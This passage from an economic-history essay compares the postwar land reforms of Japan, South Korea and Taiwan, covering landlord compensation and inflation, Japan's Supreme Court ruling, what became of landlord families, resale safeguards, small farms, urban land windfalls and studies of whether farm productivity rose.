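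The other half lost value while the landlords waited. According to K-Developedia's *Forging an Economy from Chaos*, inflation ran between 20 and 400 per cent a year from 1946 to 1957. The state had paid 97 per cent of the compensation by 1963, but at fixed official prices. Many landlords had long since sold their certificates to brokers for 30 to 60 per cent of face value. On the example hectare, such a landlord got 45 to 90 sacks for a field that had earned him 55 to 60 a year. Speculators with political connections bought certificates cheaply and used them at full value to pay for state-owned factories.

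### Taiwan: grain, bonds and shares

Taiwan charged 250 sacks for the hectare, plus interest at 4 per cent a year, in twenty half-yearly instalments. Each instalment was about 15.3 sacks, which came to about 31 a year and 306 over ten years. Taiwan Review put the yearly payment at 25 per cent of the crop for the land and 5 per cent in interest, with another 10 per cent for land tax, water charges and household tax. The total, 40 per cent, was about the same share that a tenant gave up in capped rent, the water charge and household tax.

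The government had intended buyers' annual payments to match the capped rent, so the 1953 sale did not raise a buyer's income until he had finished paying. The rent cap had already raised tenants' incomes four years earlier. The sale gave them the land and replaced a rent they would have paid indefinitely with payments that would end in 1963.

Most buyers paid on time at first. Taiwan Review's *Observations on the Payment of the Land Purchase Price* (1954) reports that by the end of August 1953 the government had collected 98 per cent of the first instalment, not counting farmers it had excused because of crop failure. The magazine took this as a sign of enthusiasm, but buyers also risked losing their land to the state if they were more than four months late.

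Payment in kind caused problems that cash would have avoided. Sugar cane takes 18 months to ripen, so cane growers could not deliver a crop every six months. Around Taichung and Changhua, typhoons had damaged the rice, and warehouses turned away grain that was too light. A farmer whose crop failed could postpone his payment if he reported the failure within ten days, but many reported it to the wrong office. Others could not afford transport to a distant warehouse, and some borrowed from moneylenders to pay.

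Landlords received 70 per cent of the price in bonds and 30 per cent in shares of state-owned companies. The bonds were payable in rice for paddy and in sweet potatoes for dry land, over ten years and with 4 per cent interest. For the example hectare, a landlord got bonds for 175 sacks, which would pay him about 21 sacks a year, and shares that the government valued at 75 sacks. His capped rent had been 37.5 sacks a year, before land tax.

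In March 1953 the government planned to offer shares in five companies, which made cement, paper and pulp, fertiliser, and industrial, mining, farm and forest products. It would collect 250 sacks of grain from the buyer and owe the landlord only 175, so it would keep the other 75 as payment for the companies. Taiwan Review estimated this income at 40 million kilograms of unhulled rice a year and suggested adding it to a reserve fund that guaranteed the bonds. The landlord could not refuse the shares or bargain over their value, and the higher the government set that value, the fewer shares it had to hand over.

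Kim and Wang, citing a 1992 study by Liu, write that both the bonds and the shares were "undervalued" and that local elites soon acquired the shares. Kim and Wang give no figures, but they probably mean that landlords could sell their bonds and shares only for less than the official value, and that people with ready money bought them. The official view, repeated in Taiwan Review's *Land Reform* (1963), is instead that the government treated landlords fairly.

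The case against the bonds holds without Liu's study, because 4 per cent was a low return on a compulsory ten-year loan. If a landlord could have earned 10 per cent a year elsewhere, bonds for 175 sacks were worth about 133 sacks to him when he received them. At 20 per cent they were worth about 91. These rates are only illustrations, but the fact that buyers borrowed from moneylenders suggests that village credit cost far more than 4 per cent. The value of the shares is harder to judge without their market prices, but most landlords probably received compensation worth well under the 250 sacks that the act promised.

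### Money and grain

| Sacks, for a hectare yielding 100 a year | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rent, each year | 50 | 55–60 | 50 |
| Price to the buyer when set | 253 | 150 | 250 plus interest |
| Buyer's planned payment, each year | 15 for 24 years | 30 for 5 years | 31 for 10 years |
| What the price came to in practice | 22 in 1948, 6 in 1950 | 150, often paid late | 250 plus interest |
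| Promised to the landlord | 326, less on large holdings | 150, less for large owners | 175 in bonds, 75 in shares |
| What the landlord's claim was worth | 28 in 1948, 8 in 1950 | 45–90 if he sold his certificates | Probably well under 250 |

Inflation shifts wealth from creditors to debtors when debts are fixed in money. In Japan, both the tenants' payments and the landlords' compensation were fixed in yen, so rising prices transferred almost the whole value of the land from landlords to tenants. Taiwan fixed both the buyers' payments and the landlords' bonds in grain, so their real value stayed roughly as the act had set it.

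South Korea combined the two systems to the disadvantage of both sides. Buyers owed a fixed quantity of grain, so inflation did not reduce their debt, while landlords waited for payment in won, which was losing value. By 1954 the government had collected 62 per cent of the grain due on land it had bought from Korean owners. It paid the landlords at official prices, and sometimes did not pay them.

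Taiwan's officials had learned from Japan's experience. Taiwan Review described the Japanese bonds as looking "almost like confiscation", and Ladejinsky regretted on a visit in July 1953 that Japan had not used bonds in kind. Taiwan had also had its own hyperinflation after 1945, so landlords there would have had little trust in a promise of money.

Japan's tenants could have become owners without the windfall. If they had paid their instalments in rice at the 1945 rate, they would have handed over about 15 sacks a year, less than a third of the old rent, and the landlords would have received close to the original price. The payments would have lasted much longer than Korea's or Taiwan's, but each would have been half the size.

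### Purchase or confiscation

Ouchi concludes that Japan's landlords were in effect expropriated without compensation. *The Fable of Land Reform* also calls the reform an expropriation, of investors who had put their money into leases. Grad thought the purchases "tantamount to confiscation" but saw no reason to feel especially sorry for the landlords, since inflation had also ruined people who held government bonds, and others had lost their homes or breadwinners in the war. He added that landowners had benefited from the same frozen prices when they paid the capital levy of 1947. One landowner he knew had paid the whole tax on his property by selling three clocks on the black market.

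Many landlords sued. Article 29 of Japan's new constitution let the state take private property for public use only with "just compensation". One owner argued that his dry field, taken in November 1947, was worth more than a price calculated in 1945. The Supreme Court rejected his claim by eleven votes to four. A later judgment of the same court dates the ruling to 23 December 1953, though Ouchi dates it to 1956.

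The majority held that just compensation meant a reasonable sum, based on prices that could have existed under the economic conditions of the time, and that it did not have to equal a free-market price. Since 1938 the state had restricted the sale and use of farmland, frozen the rent and then the price, and converted rent into cash. In the majority's view, a landlord by 1946 owned little more than the right to a fixed sum of money each year, and the formula paid him for that. The judges added that a reform this drastic would not have come so quickly without Allied orders, but that it followed the direction of Japan's own earlier policy.

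The majority also had to explain why the price of land had stayed the same while rice became so much more expensive. They said the state had raised the price of rice mainly to cover farmers' higher costs, which landlords did not bear. This argument is weak because the formula had derived the land's value from the difference between the crop's price and the cost of growing it. If both rise tenfold, so does the difference. The majority's stronger point was that a landlord's rent was frozen in yen, so inflation would have ruined his income even if he had kept the land. However, he would still have owned the land and could have hoped that the controls would end.

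The dissenting judges disagreed with the majority on different grounds. Justice Mano argued that just compensation meant the full value of each field. The law let owners sue for a higher price, and he thought they should be able to sue for the full value even if it exceeded the official maximum. This would not have stopped the reform, because ownership passed to the state whatever the courts later decided about the money. The extra cost would have come out of the national budget, and he thought the whole nation should bear it.

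Justice Saito pointed out that the government had since raised its multiples sevenfold, from 40 to 280 for paddy and from 48 to 336 for dry fields. He took this as proof that the old price was no longer reasonable. Even the new price was less than half the value of a year's crop at the 1950 price of rice.

Justices Inoue and Iwamatsu went furthest, calling the reform revolutionary and saying that it had taken effect outside the constitution, on the orders of the occupation's commander. In their view, landlords had submitted because they had no choice, and now that Japan was independent again, its courts could not apply a rule that denied owners a fair price. They accepted that owners could not get their land back, but would have let those whose cases were still open sue for its proper value. They feared that the majority's reasoning would allow later governments to take property in the same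 way.

The judges' underlying disagreement was over whether to start from the land's value after years of controls or its value before them. On the first view, the formula was defensible in 1945 and became unjust only through inflation. On the second, the state had already taken much of the landlords' property before it bought any land. The same question arises in Taiwan, where two and a half years' crop was a fair price for land under the cap but only about 70 per cent of the 350 sacks it might have fetched without the cap. A government that can cut the value of property by regulation and then pay only for what remains can make almost any taking look like a purchase. But part of the old value came from rents that tenants paid because they had nowhere else to go, and a reformer need not accept that landlords were entitled to compensation for that part.

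In Taiwan the complaint concerns who lost land as well as what they received. A Taipei Times article (2007) argues that the KMT called 106,049 households landlords although most of them owned only a few thousand square metres. It exaggerates by implying that anyone who rented out land lost it, since a sole owner could keep three chia of average paddy. But this was true of many small joint owners, because only certain joint owners, such as widows or brothers who had inherited together, could apply to keep any rented land.

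SaKong and Koh (2010) agree that South Korea paid landlords much less than the market price, but they compare the reform with other proposals of the time. The left wanted to take the land without payment and give it away, as the north had done, and centrist groups wanted to pay the landlords but charge the farmers nothing. Landlords did better with depreciating certificates than they would have under the left's plan. The comparison makes the Korean reform look moderate, but it does not show that the landlords received a fair price.

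Under a 1965 law, documented in the National Archives of Japan's *Records of Agricultural Land Purchase Stipends*, the Japanese state paid landlords additional stipends for the farmland it had bought and issued treasury bonds for the purpose. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1953 that the original price was just, so the Diet had no legal obligation to pay.

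## What became of the landlords, and what kept the land from returning to them

Accounts often conclude that the three reforms dismantled the landlord class, a claim that can be read in three ways. The evidence is strongest that landlords lost their land, weaker that they lost the rent and local power that came with it, and weakest that their families lost their place in society.

### How much land the landlords lost

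Most figures for Japan show a similar fall in tenancy. Tenants worked 46 per cent of the farmland at the end of 1945, and Ouchi puts their share at about 10 per cent in 1950 and 6 per cent in 1955. *Post war land reform and the impact on planning in Japan* (Amati and Parker, 2006) reports that between 1941 and 1950 the share fell from 53.1 to 10.9 per cent on paddy and from 37.2 to 8.5 per cent on dry fields.

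Taiwan's figures are harder to reconcile. Chiang and colleagues report that farmers owned about 90 per cent of the land after the reform, while Kim and Wang report that more than a fifth of farm households were still full tenants.

| | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, farmland owned by its farmers | 51% | 89% | Chiang and colleagues |
| Japan, households owning nearly all the land they farm | 32.8% (1946) | 61.9% (1950) | Amati and Parker |
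| Taiwan, farmland owned by its farmers | 59% | 90% | Chiang and colleagues |
| Taiwan, households that are full tenants | 36.3% | 21.5% | Kim and Wang |
| Taiwan, households owning all their land, median township | 32% (1950) | 64% (1961) | Kim and Wang |

The reforms look more complete when measured by land than by households. In Japan in 1950, tenants worked only a tenth of the land, but 38 per cent of farm households still rented some of the land they farmed. Many families had rented from several landlords, and they bought some of their plots but kept renting the others. Ouchi classes only 5 per cent of households as full tenants by then.

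The same difference explains only part of the gap in Taiwan. If farmers owned 90 per cent of the land, full tenants could make up a fifth of households only if their farms were less than half the average size. The 59 per cent is probably the share left after subtracting the 41.2 per cent that tenants worked in 1949. If so, it includes the 8.4 per cent that public enterprises and government offices held, and farmers owned only about half the land.

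The 90 per cent figure also looks high for the 1950s. By Kim and Wang's count, the state sold 24 per cent of the farmland, and tenants bought about another 2 per cent privately between 1949 and 1952. Adding these to the 59 per cent gives 85 per cent, so the 90 per cent figure may be for a later year.

South Korea has no reliable figure for how much land was rented after its reform, because it banned tenancy and anyone who still rented land had reason to hide it. Sales by the American and Korean authorities, together with private sales before June 1949, transferred up to two-thirds of the land that tenants had rented at the end of 1945. Landlords sold some of the remainder after June 1949, kept some under the exemptions, and probably went on renting out the rest.

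Estimates for Korea also differ because writers divide by different totals. Chiang and colleagues cite a 1949 estimate that the American sale transferred 29.6 per cent of all tenanted land. The sale covered about 17 per cent of the land that tenants rented in 1945, but close to 30 per cent of what they still rented in June 1949. *Tenancy, Land Redistribution, and Economic Growth*, a Korean study, puts full tenants at almost 50 per cent of farmers and part-tenants at 20 per cent. These figures are well below those for 1942, but they cover the colonial period as a whole.

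Some land in Japan went back to landlords. According to Ouchi, government statistics show that about a third of the growth in owner-farmed land since 1950 came from landlords taking back fields from tenants to farm themselves, and the rest from tenants buying land. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell by four percentage points between 1950 and 1955, so landlords recovered a little over 1 per cent of Japan's farmland. The state had earlier resold about 38 per cent.

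### Rent and power in the village

The five-hectare family from the earlier example farmed one and a half hectares itself and rented out the rest to seven tenants. The table shows what each household kept from the annual crop, assuming the old rent was half the crop and buyers had finished paying for their land. It leaves out taxes and farming costs.

| Sacks a year | Landlord family | Each new owner | Each remaining tenant |
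|---|---|---|---|
| Before reform | 325 | – | 25 |
| Japan | 150, plus a small money rent | 50 | Nearly 50 |
| South Korea | 150 | 50 | – |
| Taiwan | 206 | 50 | 31 |

The landlord's income fell from thirteen times his tenants' to about three times the new owners' in Japan and South Korea, and four times in Taiwan. He was still the biggest farmer among them. If his family had moved to the city and rented out all five hectares, it would have lost its whole rent of 250 sacks in Japan and South Korea, but would still have collected about 112 sacks in Taiwan.

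The reforms therefore hurt families who lived on rent much more than families who also farmed. Ouchi writes that "some millions" of Japanese landlords depended entirely on rent and lost their livelihood at once. That number must be too high. Japan had only about 150,000 owners of five cho or more, and a family that rented out half a cho received at most half the rice grown on it. Most landlords must have had a farm, a job or a business as well.

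Before the war, the top 3 per cent of Japanese landholders owned 29 per cent of the land and the bottom 75 per cent owned less than 34 per cent, according to figures Chiang and colleagues take from Ladejinsky's papers. The reform made landownership more equal, but its effect on incomes across the country is less clear. Using Japanese tax records, Chiaki Moriguchi and Emmanuel Saez found that the richest 1 per cent's share of all income fell during the war, from nearly a fifth in the late 1930s to less than a tenth by 1945, before the state had bought any land.

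Farm rent was also too small a share of the economy to explain a fall of that size. Grad estimated that it took about 18 per cent of the value of Japan's farm output in 1937. Agriculture produced roughly a fifth of national income, so farm rent came to less than 4 per cent of national income, and small landlords received much of that. The land reform may have helped to keep inequality low after the war, but wartime controls, bombing and inflation had done more to reduce it.

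Farming was a much larger part of the economy in South Korea and Taiwan than in Japan, so the reforms probably had more effect on inequality there. K-Developedia credits the Korean reform with reducing inequality and putting everyone "on a more or less equal footing", but it gives no figures. The Korean War destroyed property and inflation wiped out savings in the same few years, so the reform's own effect is hard to measure.

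Landlords lost local power more clearly than they lost income. According to Huizer (1971), about a third of the members of Japan's Diet directly represented the landowning class around 1900. Landlords could influence their tenants' votes because they could take away their fields, which the reform prevented. Kawagoe's *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan* (World Bank, 1999), though otherwise critical of the reform, concludes that it demolished a class structure based on landholding and that landlords were "no longer supreme".

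Many former landlords still held village office. Ouchi explains that landlords and their children were relatively well educated, so a considerable number found posts in village offices and farm co-operatives. Others went into professions, and some fell into poverty. The presence of former landlords in village office is compatible with Kawagoe's conclusion, because they could no longer evict anyone.

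Some of the old deference to landlords had never depended on rent. Amati and Parker describe how landowning families in earlier centuries set up branch families on plots too small to support them. The branches supplied labour to the main family in return for capital. The transfer of title did not end these obligations, and selling land outside the group could still look like a betrayal.

### The landlords' families afterwards

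The state paid Taiwan's landlords partly in shares of government companies, but most received too little in shares to become industrialists, despite the claims of the reform's defenders. The shares for a typical joint owner's land were worth about nine months' crop. Few people could have started a business with that, especially if they had to sell the shares below their official value.

A different group seems to have taken control of the companies. Kim and Wang cite a 2021 study by Hong, which found that prewar local elites, rather than landlords compensated with shares, dominated the companies' boards after 1954. This contradicts the usual story, though some families belonged to both groups. The Koos of Lukang, who had grown rich under Japanese rule and owned a great deal of land, ended up running Taiwan Cement. Hong's finding covers only the boards, not what happened to landlords who used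 the money to open a shop or educate their children.

Paying landlords with shares in state companies did not by itself move capital from land into industry, because the factories already existed and the shares did not pay for any new ones. Industry could have gained only if the new owners ran the companies better than the state had, or if the government invested the grain it collected from the farmers.

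Few Korean landlords became industrialists through the reform, because many had sold the compensation certificates they could have used to buy state-owned factories. Those who endowed schools in time did better, since their families could remain influential as founders.

The strongest claim about the landlord families comes from K-Developedia, which says the reform made individual effort, rather than family wealth, the most important determinant of success in South Korea. Testing this would require data comparing the incomes or schooling of landlords' children and grandchildren with those of their tenants' descendants. Kim and Lee (2025), who study the Korean reform's effect on education, describe the evidence on schooling as scarce even for the families who received land.

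The best comparison is with mainland China, where the communists took landlords' property without payment and persecuted them and their children for decades. Alberto Alesina and colleagues reported in 2020 that the grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite, mostly landlords and rich peasants, earned about 16 per cent more than other people of their generation and had spent longer in school. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan treated landlords much more mildly. Landlords there kept their houses, savings and education, and their children could go to university, so their families probably kept at least as much of their advantage as the Chinese families did.

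The reforms dismantled the landlord class, if the term means people who lived on rent and had power over their tenants. They are much less likely to have pushed those families down to the level of their former tenants.

### How the three governments kept the land from changing hands

Land could have returned to landlords either through repeal of the reform by a later government or through ordinary sales, which was how many Japanese farmers had become tenants in the nineteenth century. SCAP's 1945 memorandum had asked for safeguards against this, including protection from exploitation by food processors and distributors.

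A government could restrict who sold land, who bought it, or who rented it out.

| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Needed official permission | Ban until the buyer had paid for the land | Ban for ten years, unless the buyer paid early |
| Buying | Farmers only, up to about 3 hectares (12 in Hokkaido) | Farmers only, up to 3 chongbo | No fixed ceiling on land a family farmed itself |
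| Renting out | Only by residents, up to about 1 hectare | Ban | Allowed on land the landlord had kept, at capped rents |

In Taiwan, the ban on resale lasted ten years, the same period over which buyers paid for their land, and officials regularly visited to check that the new owners were still farming. Because a buyer was free to sell once he had paid off his debt, the ban protected the state's claim on the land as well as the farmer. According to Taiwan Today, no farmer could own more land than his immediate family could till. The 1953 act set no such limit in hectares, but its rule on hired hands had much the same effect.

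South Korea's ban on sales failed to prevent informal transfers in the 1950s. The ceiling and the ban on non-farmers were meant to stop buyers from becoming a new landlord class, but officials could not easily check who was buying because informal sales did not appear in the register. Tenancy also came back, and by the mid-1980s farmers were renting around 30 per cent of their land, much of it from people who had inherited fields and moved to the cities. These owners had little of the old landlords' power, because their tenants could also leave for the cities.

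Payment terms also affected whether buyers kept their land. Payments were light in Japan and no heavier than the capped rent in Taiwan, so buyers in both places were under less pressure to sell. South Korea had the strictest rules against resale and the lowest land price, but it probably had the most resales, because it required buyers to pay within five years while taxing them heavily.

Japan's main safeguard was the Agricultural Land Law, which combined the existing rules in a single act. According to Amati and Parker, the Japanese government entrenched the new pattern of ownership with this law. Prime Minister Yoshida's conservative government passed it in July 1952, less than three months after the occupation ended. The Americans could no longer order the government to keep the reform, but a cabinet from the same conservative camp that had resisted it in 1945 made it permanent.

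Farmers in each municipality also elected an agricultural committee. According to Godo (2007), in *The Puzzle of Small Farming in Japan*, anyone who wanted to buy or rent farmland needed the committee's permission and had to show that he could farm and would get on with his neighbours. Under the law he describes, farmers with more than half a hectare could vote. The committees gave the district's owner-farmers the power landlords had once held to decide who could work a field.

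### Why Japan kept the land reform and reversed others

The conservative government could have tried to undo the land reform, since it undid or weakened other reforms. From 1947 the United States began to treat Japan as a future ally against the Soviet Union, and SCAP put economic recovery ahead of social change. It had planned to break up 325 large companies but broke up 11. It encouraged trade unions at first, then banned a general strike in 1947 and had public employees stripped of the right to strike. Thousands of wartime politicians and officials it had removed returned to public life. In 1954, after the occupation, Japan put the police back under national control.

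SCAP did not soften the land reform in the same way. It issued its order against obstruction in February 1948, after the change in policy had begun. Sebald (1948), in *The Acting Political Adviser in Japan (Sebald) to the Secretary of State*, forwarded the order to Washington and noted its description of land reform as essential to a free and democratic Japan. That June, Grad wrote that the reform, if successful, might produce "results more lasting than those of any other reform". Its results have lasted, but women's right to vote and the new constitution have lasted just as long.

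The land reform may have lasted partly because it was almost finished before American policy changed. By 1950 the state had resold nearly all the land, whereas most of the planned company break-ups had not begun. SCAP could simply drop the break-ups, but undoing the land reform would have meant taking fields back from millions of families. Finishing a reform was not enough to make it last, however, since the occupation had also finished dividing the national police into local forces, and Japan reversed that within a few years.

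The number of farmers who gained land may be another reason it did not return to the landlords, but unions had millions of members too. Each farmer held legal title to particular fields, while a union's strength depended on rights that the government could narrow by decree.

Japan's conservatives had helped to secure the former tenants' titles to the land. An early American draft of the constitution gave the state ultimate ownership of land. According to Amati and Parker, Yoshida insisted on wording close to that of the 1889 constitution, which made the right to property inviolable. The landlords' lawsuits failed despite this wording. But once the land had changed hands, the wording protected the former tenants, because a government that wanted to return their fields to the landlords would have had to pay the tenants just compensation.

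The land reform also suited the new American policy, though it had not always seemed to. Amati and Parker quote an officer on MacArthur's staff who called an early version of the bill "rank Communism", and they describe a division within the occupation between officials who wanted social reform and those who wanted production. By 1948 both groups could support a programme that created small property owners, whereas strong unions and weak companies now seemed to hinder recovery.

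This explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for the police and the unions as well as the land. It also explains why Japan's government adjusted the reform without reversing it. The government freed land prices in 1950 and paid the old landlords extra money in 1965, but neither measure gave them back their fields. By then the governing party also depended on farmers' support.

### Small farms

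The reforms transferred land to the people already farming it, so farms stayed about as small as before. The average farm in Japan was about one hectare. Korea's 1949 survey implies an average of 0.84 chongbo, and the families who bought private land in Taiwan in 1953 acquired an average of 0.71 hectares.

This did little harm while families did most of the work by hand. Godo describes the traditional Japanese village as a sensible system for its time. Each family had several tiny plots scattered among its neighbours' plots, all fed by the same stream, so everyone could see whether the others were looking after their fields. The disadvantages appeared when tractors and other machines made larger fields cheaper to work.

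By the 2000s, Japan's agriculture ministry and most researchers put the best farm size at 15 hectares or more, but nearly three-quarters of the land was still in farms of less than three hectares. The ministry estimated that moving the land to farms of the best size would halve the average cost of farm products. Japanese rice cost about two and a half times as much as imported rice of similar quality, so halving its cost would have removed most of the difference.

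Taiwan and South Korea had similar problems. Taiwan Review's *Whither Land Reform?* (1991) accepts that by the late 1950s the reform had not led to efficient land use, and the government turned to redrawing the boundaries of farmers' scattered plots. K-Developedia says that South Korea's limits on landholding held back large farms and contributed to slow productivity growth later.

The rules that prevented a new landlord class also stopped successful farmers from expanding. A three-hectare ceiling applied equally to a rich townsman who wanted tenants and a skilled farmer who wanted a bigger farm. In Japan, tenant protections meant that a farmer who wanted more land could seldom rent it. Godo writes that owners were unwilling to lease their land because law and custom made it hard to get back.

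The ceiling on landholdings cannot be the whole explanation, because Japan abolished it in 1970 and farms remained small. In 1987 Uchtmann et al. wrote that the government was still struggling to persuade small part-time farmers to leave the land. The owners had little need to sell. Many had jobs in the city and farmed at weekends, and by the 2000s their households earned more on average than those of urban workers.

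### Windfalls from land near cities

Godo argues that the owners were waiting to sell their land for building. He compares the value of a tenth of a hectare of paddy as farmland in 1999 with its actual price.

| Million yen per tenth of a hectare | Least populated areas | Middle | Most populated areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of what the land could earn from farming | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Price when sold for farming | 1.8 | 8.4 | 46.2 |
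| Price when sold for building | 16.8 | 30.1 | 78.7 |

The value from farming is a national average, so it is the same in every column. Even in the least populated areas, a farmer buying land had to pay more than three times its value from farming. Owners converted about 0.5 per cent of Japan's farmland to other uses each year, so a family had a roughly 15 per cent chance of converting its land within a generation. A 15 per cent chance of 16.8 million yen is worth about 2.5 million, more than the 1.8 million an owner would get by selling to a neighbour. This calculation ignores the years of waiting, but the owner could keep farming in the meantime.

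Across the country, the money farmers made from converting land between 1990 and 1994 was equal to 138 per cent of the value of everything they grew. Between 2000 and 2003 it was still 82 per cent, and about half even outside the big cities.

Zoning should have limited this. Nearly 80 per cent of Japan's farmland lay in zones reserved for agriculture, where owners paid less tax and received more subsidies but could not build. In South Korea, which had similar zones, the share was about half. But Japanese municipalities could redraw the zones. The agriculture ministry told them not to change the boundaries for at least five years except in very rare cases, but more than half changed them more than twice a year. A farmer could therefore collect the subsidies for decades and then have his field rezoned when a developer made an offer.

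Godo blames farmers' political influence, arguing that farmers preferred small farming communities because these were good at pressuring officials. He relies heavily on his own earlier research and admits that most Japanese scholars treat small farms as a historical legacy. The prices support his account of the owners' motives, but they are weaker evidence that farmers deliberately kept their communities small, since a family holding out for a high price would behave the same way whatever its politics.

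The land reform determined who received these gains. In 1947 a tenant paid about 758 yen for a tenth of a cho of average paddy. If his family sold it for building in 1999, even in a thinly populated area, they received about 16.8 million yen, more than 20,000 times as much. The price of rice had risen only a few hundredfold since 1945. Without the reform, the windfall would have gone to the landlord's family, so the reform spread it among far more people. But tenants' families gained little if their fields were in remote villages rather than near a growing town.

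Amati and Parker argue that the reform also made Japanese cities harder to plan. After the war, Tokyo tried to keep a belt of open land around the city, but the belt shrank from 14,016 to 9,871 hectares between 1948 and 1955. A second attempt in the late 1950s provided no compensation for owners who could not build. Sixteen towns and villages west of Tokyo formed an association to oppose it and demonstrated in the city centre, and some farmers won the right to develop 20 to 30 per cent of their land. The government dropped the plan in 1965.

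Amati and Parker think the reform contributed by multiplying the number of owners who could object and by removing tenants, who might have resisted building because they would have lost their livelihoods. The first point is more convincing than the second, because Japanese landlords had often been able to evict tenants who were in the way. The planners also had other problems, since large landowners had lobbied against the first belt as well, the agriculture ministry left it out of its plans, and the national government wanted Tokyo to grow. Amati and Parker call their conclusion tentative and note that nobody has checked whether the few farms that kept their tenants were less likely to become building land.

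## Testing whether the farms produced more

Defenders of the three reforms also claim that tenants farmed better once they owned their fields, and that the bigger harvests helped build modern industry. Harvests grew after the reforms, but farmers were also recovering from war and getting more fertiliser and better seed, so the growth alone does not show that ownership caused it.

### What an extra sack is worth to a tenant

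The standard theory concerns tenants who pay a share of the crop as rent. Economists call the problem it describes Marshallian inefficiency, after Alfred Marshall, who wrote about it in the late nineteenth century. Suppose one more round of weeding would raise the harvest on a hectare from 100 sacks to 110, and the farmer would do the extra work only for at least 6 sacks.

| Sacks | Owner | Tenant on half shares | Tenant on a fixed rent of 50 |
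|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps without the weeding | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Keeps with the weeding | 110 | 55 | 60 |
| Gain | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Gain after the cost of the work | 4 | −1 | 4 |

If weeding adds 10 sacks to the harvest but takes 6 sacks' worth of work, a tenant on half shares gains only 5 sacks, so he leaves the weeds. A tenant on a fixed rent keeps all 10, so he has the same reason to weed as an owner-farmer, though he is much poorer.

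Kim and Lee (2025) illustrate the problem with a formula in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*. Output is z × l^0.2 × e^0.5, where l is land, e is effort and z is the farmer's skill. A farmer who keeps a share s of the output chooses the effort that maximizes his share minus e², which represents the burden of the work. His effort is proportional to s^(2/3) and his output to s^(1/3). If he keeps half the crop, he works 37 per cent less than an owner with the same land and skill, and produces 21 per cent less. If he keeps 80 per cent, he produces only 7 per cent less.

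Share rents need not have this effect if the landlord can supervise the work. The economist Steven Cheung, who applied his theory to Taiwan, argued in 1969 that a landlord could write the amount of labour into the lease and replace a tenant who did less. But Kim and Wang point out that Cheung was wrong to think Taiwan's tenants were sharecroppers.

Taiwan's 1949 rent cap should not have made tenants work harder, because their rents were fixed. If weeding added ten sacks to the harvest, a tenant who paid half the crop in rent would have kept 5 of them. Cutting the rent to 37.5 per cent would have raised that to 6.25, which could have made the work worthwhile. But a tenant on a fixed rent already kept all ten. Kim and Wang cite a study by Yeh that found the cap had little effect on productivity up to 1951.

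Ownership could still encourage long-term investment. If a tenant on a fixed rent puts 30 sacks' worth of labour into draining a field and the harvest rises by 10 sacks a year, he needs three years to recover what he put in. But a landlord who renews the lease every year can raise the rent as soon as he sees the better crop. If the landlord cannot raise the rent, he has little reason to drain the field himself. Kitamura (2018), in *Land Ownership and Development*, adds that many Japanese tenants belonged to branch families supervised by a main household, and that neighbours thought them impudent if they introduced anything new.

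The theory therefore predicts that reform would raise everyday effort mainly in South Korea, where most tenants paid a share of their crop as rent. In Japan and Taiwan, any gains should have come from investment, credit or more freedom to choose crops.

### Taiwan: public land and private land

Kim and Wang compared about 250 townships, using records of land ownership, harvests and jobs from 1950 to 1961. The purchases of private land in 1953 were largest in townships that already had more industry and better transport. Those townships might have developed differently without any reform, so Kim and Wang could not measure its effect simply by comparing places that redistributed much land with places that redistributed little.

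They therefore used an instrumental variable for each programme, one that affected how much land changed hands but would not otherwise affect later harvests. For the sale of public land, they used the share of a township's land that Japanese owners had held in 1941. For the purchase of private land, they compared the area in holdings of 3 to 5 hectares, just above the ceiling, with the area in holdings of 2 to 3 hectares, just below it. Very different amounts of land could change hands in two townships with similarly modest landowners, depending on whether their holdings were above or below the ceiling.

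Before the reform, yields, tenancy and population had changed at similar rates in townships with high and low values of each variable. But townships with more land just above the ceiling had a different number of factories, and Kim and Wang adjusted for this.

The average township transferred 8 per cent of its farmland through the public sales and 16 per cent through the private ones. Kim and Wang estimate that the public sales raised the share of households owning all their land by 7.4 percentage points, and the private ones by 23.7. The public sales raised rice yields by 6.1 per cent in the average township, about a sixth of the 43 per cent growth in yields between 1950 and 1961, while the estimated effect of the private sales on yields was close to zero.

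The gain on public land most likely came from buyers replacing sugar cane with a second rice crop. Under Japanese rule, sugar companies had lent money in advance to farmers who agreed to plant cane, and the state-owned company that took over their land kept this system. Farmers who bought the land could plant what they liked. Sugar prices were low, and cane occupied a field for about three times as long as rice, so many buyers switched. Hualien county reported that by 1953 cane grew on only 6 per cent of the company's former land there. A second crop can also improve the first, because the field gets more ploughing and manure.

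Rice output rose roughly twice as much as yields, because farmers also planted more rice. Some of this rice replaced sugar, so the increase in rice overstates the gain in total farm output. Nobody can calculate by how much, because there are no township records of sugar. The gain is also weak evidence that ownership itself raised output, since the state company could have let its tenants choose their crops without selling them the land.

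Kim and Wang suggest that the private sales failed to raise yields because they left farms too small. They estimate that these sales cut the median farm in the average township by 0.3 hectares, from about 0.5 to 0.2. At the 1961 yield of 2.4 tonnes per hectare, 0.2 hectares would produce 480 kilograms of rice, which they calculate is too little to feed one adult for a year. But they use the calorie content of cooked rice, which is mostly water. Harvested rice is dry and has more than twice as many calories per kilogram, so such a farm could feed about two adults from a single crop.

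The farm size explanation has other weaknesses. A farm too small to support a family can still produce as much per hectare as a large one. The programme also sold fields to the tenants already working them, which should have left farm sizes much the same, although families may have divided their land sooner once they owned it.

A simpler explanation is that the rent reduction had already given tenants secure leases and rents that did not rise with the harvest, and buying the land cost them about as much each year as renting it. Becoming owners therefore changed their position much less than it would have in 1948.

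Kim and Wang's method also measures the effect of only part of the 1953 programme. Most of the land the state bought came from joint owners, whom the three-hectare limit did not protect. Townships with many holdings just above the limit mainly provide evidence about the effect of taking land from sole owners. Breaking up joint holdings could have had a different effect, and some Taiwanese scholars think it left awkward, scattered plots.

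Most of the growth in yields probably came from fertiliser and new seed. Farmers used 0.235 tonnes of chemical fertiliser per hectare in 1950 and 0.437 in 1961, and American aid paid for about $188 million of fertiliser. Chianong 242, a rice variety introduced in 1956, had produced 10 to 20 per cent more in field trials. Fertiliser records for each township do not survive, so Kim and Wang looked instead at the farmers' associations that distributed the fertiliser. They found little sign that land reform had strengthened these associations. They cannot rule out island-wide effects, because a comparison between townships misses anything that changed everywhere at once.

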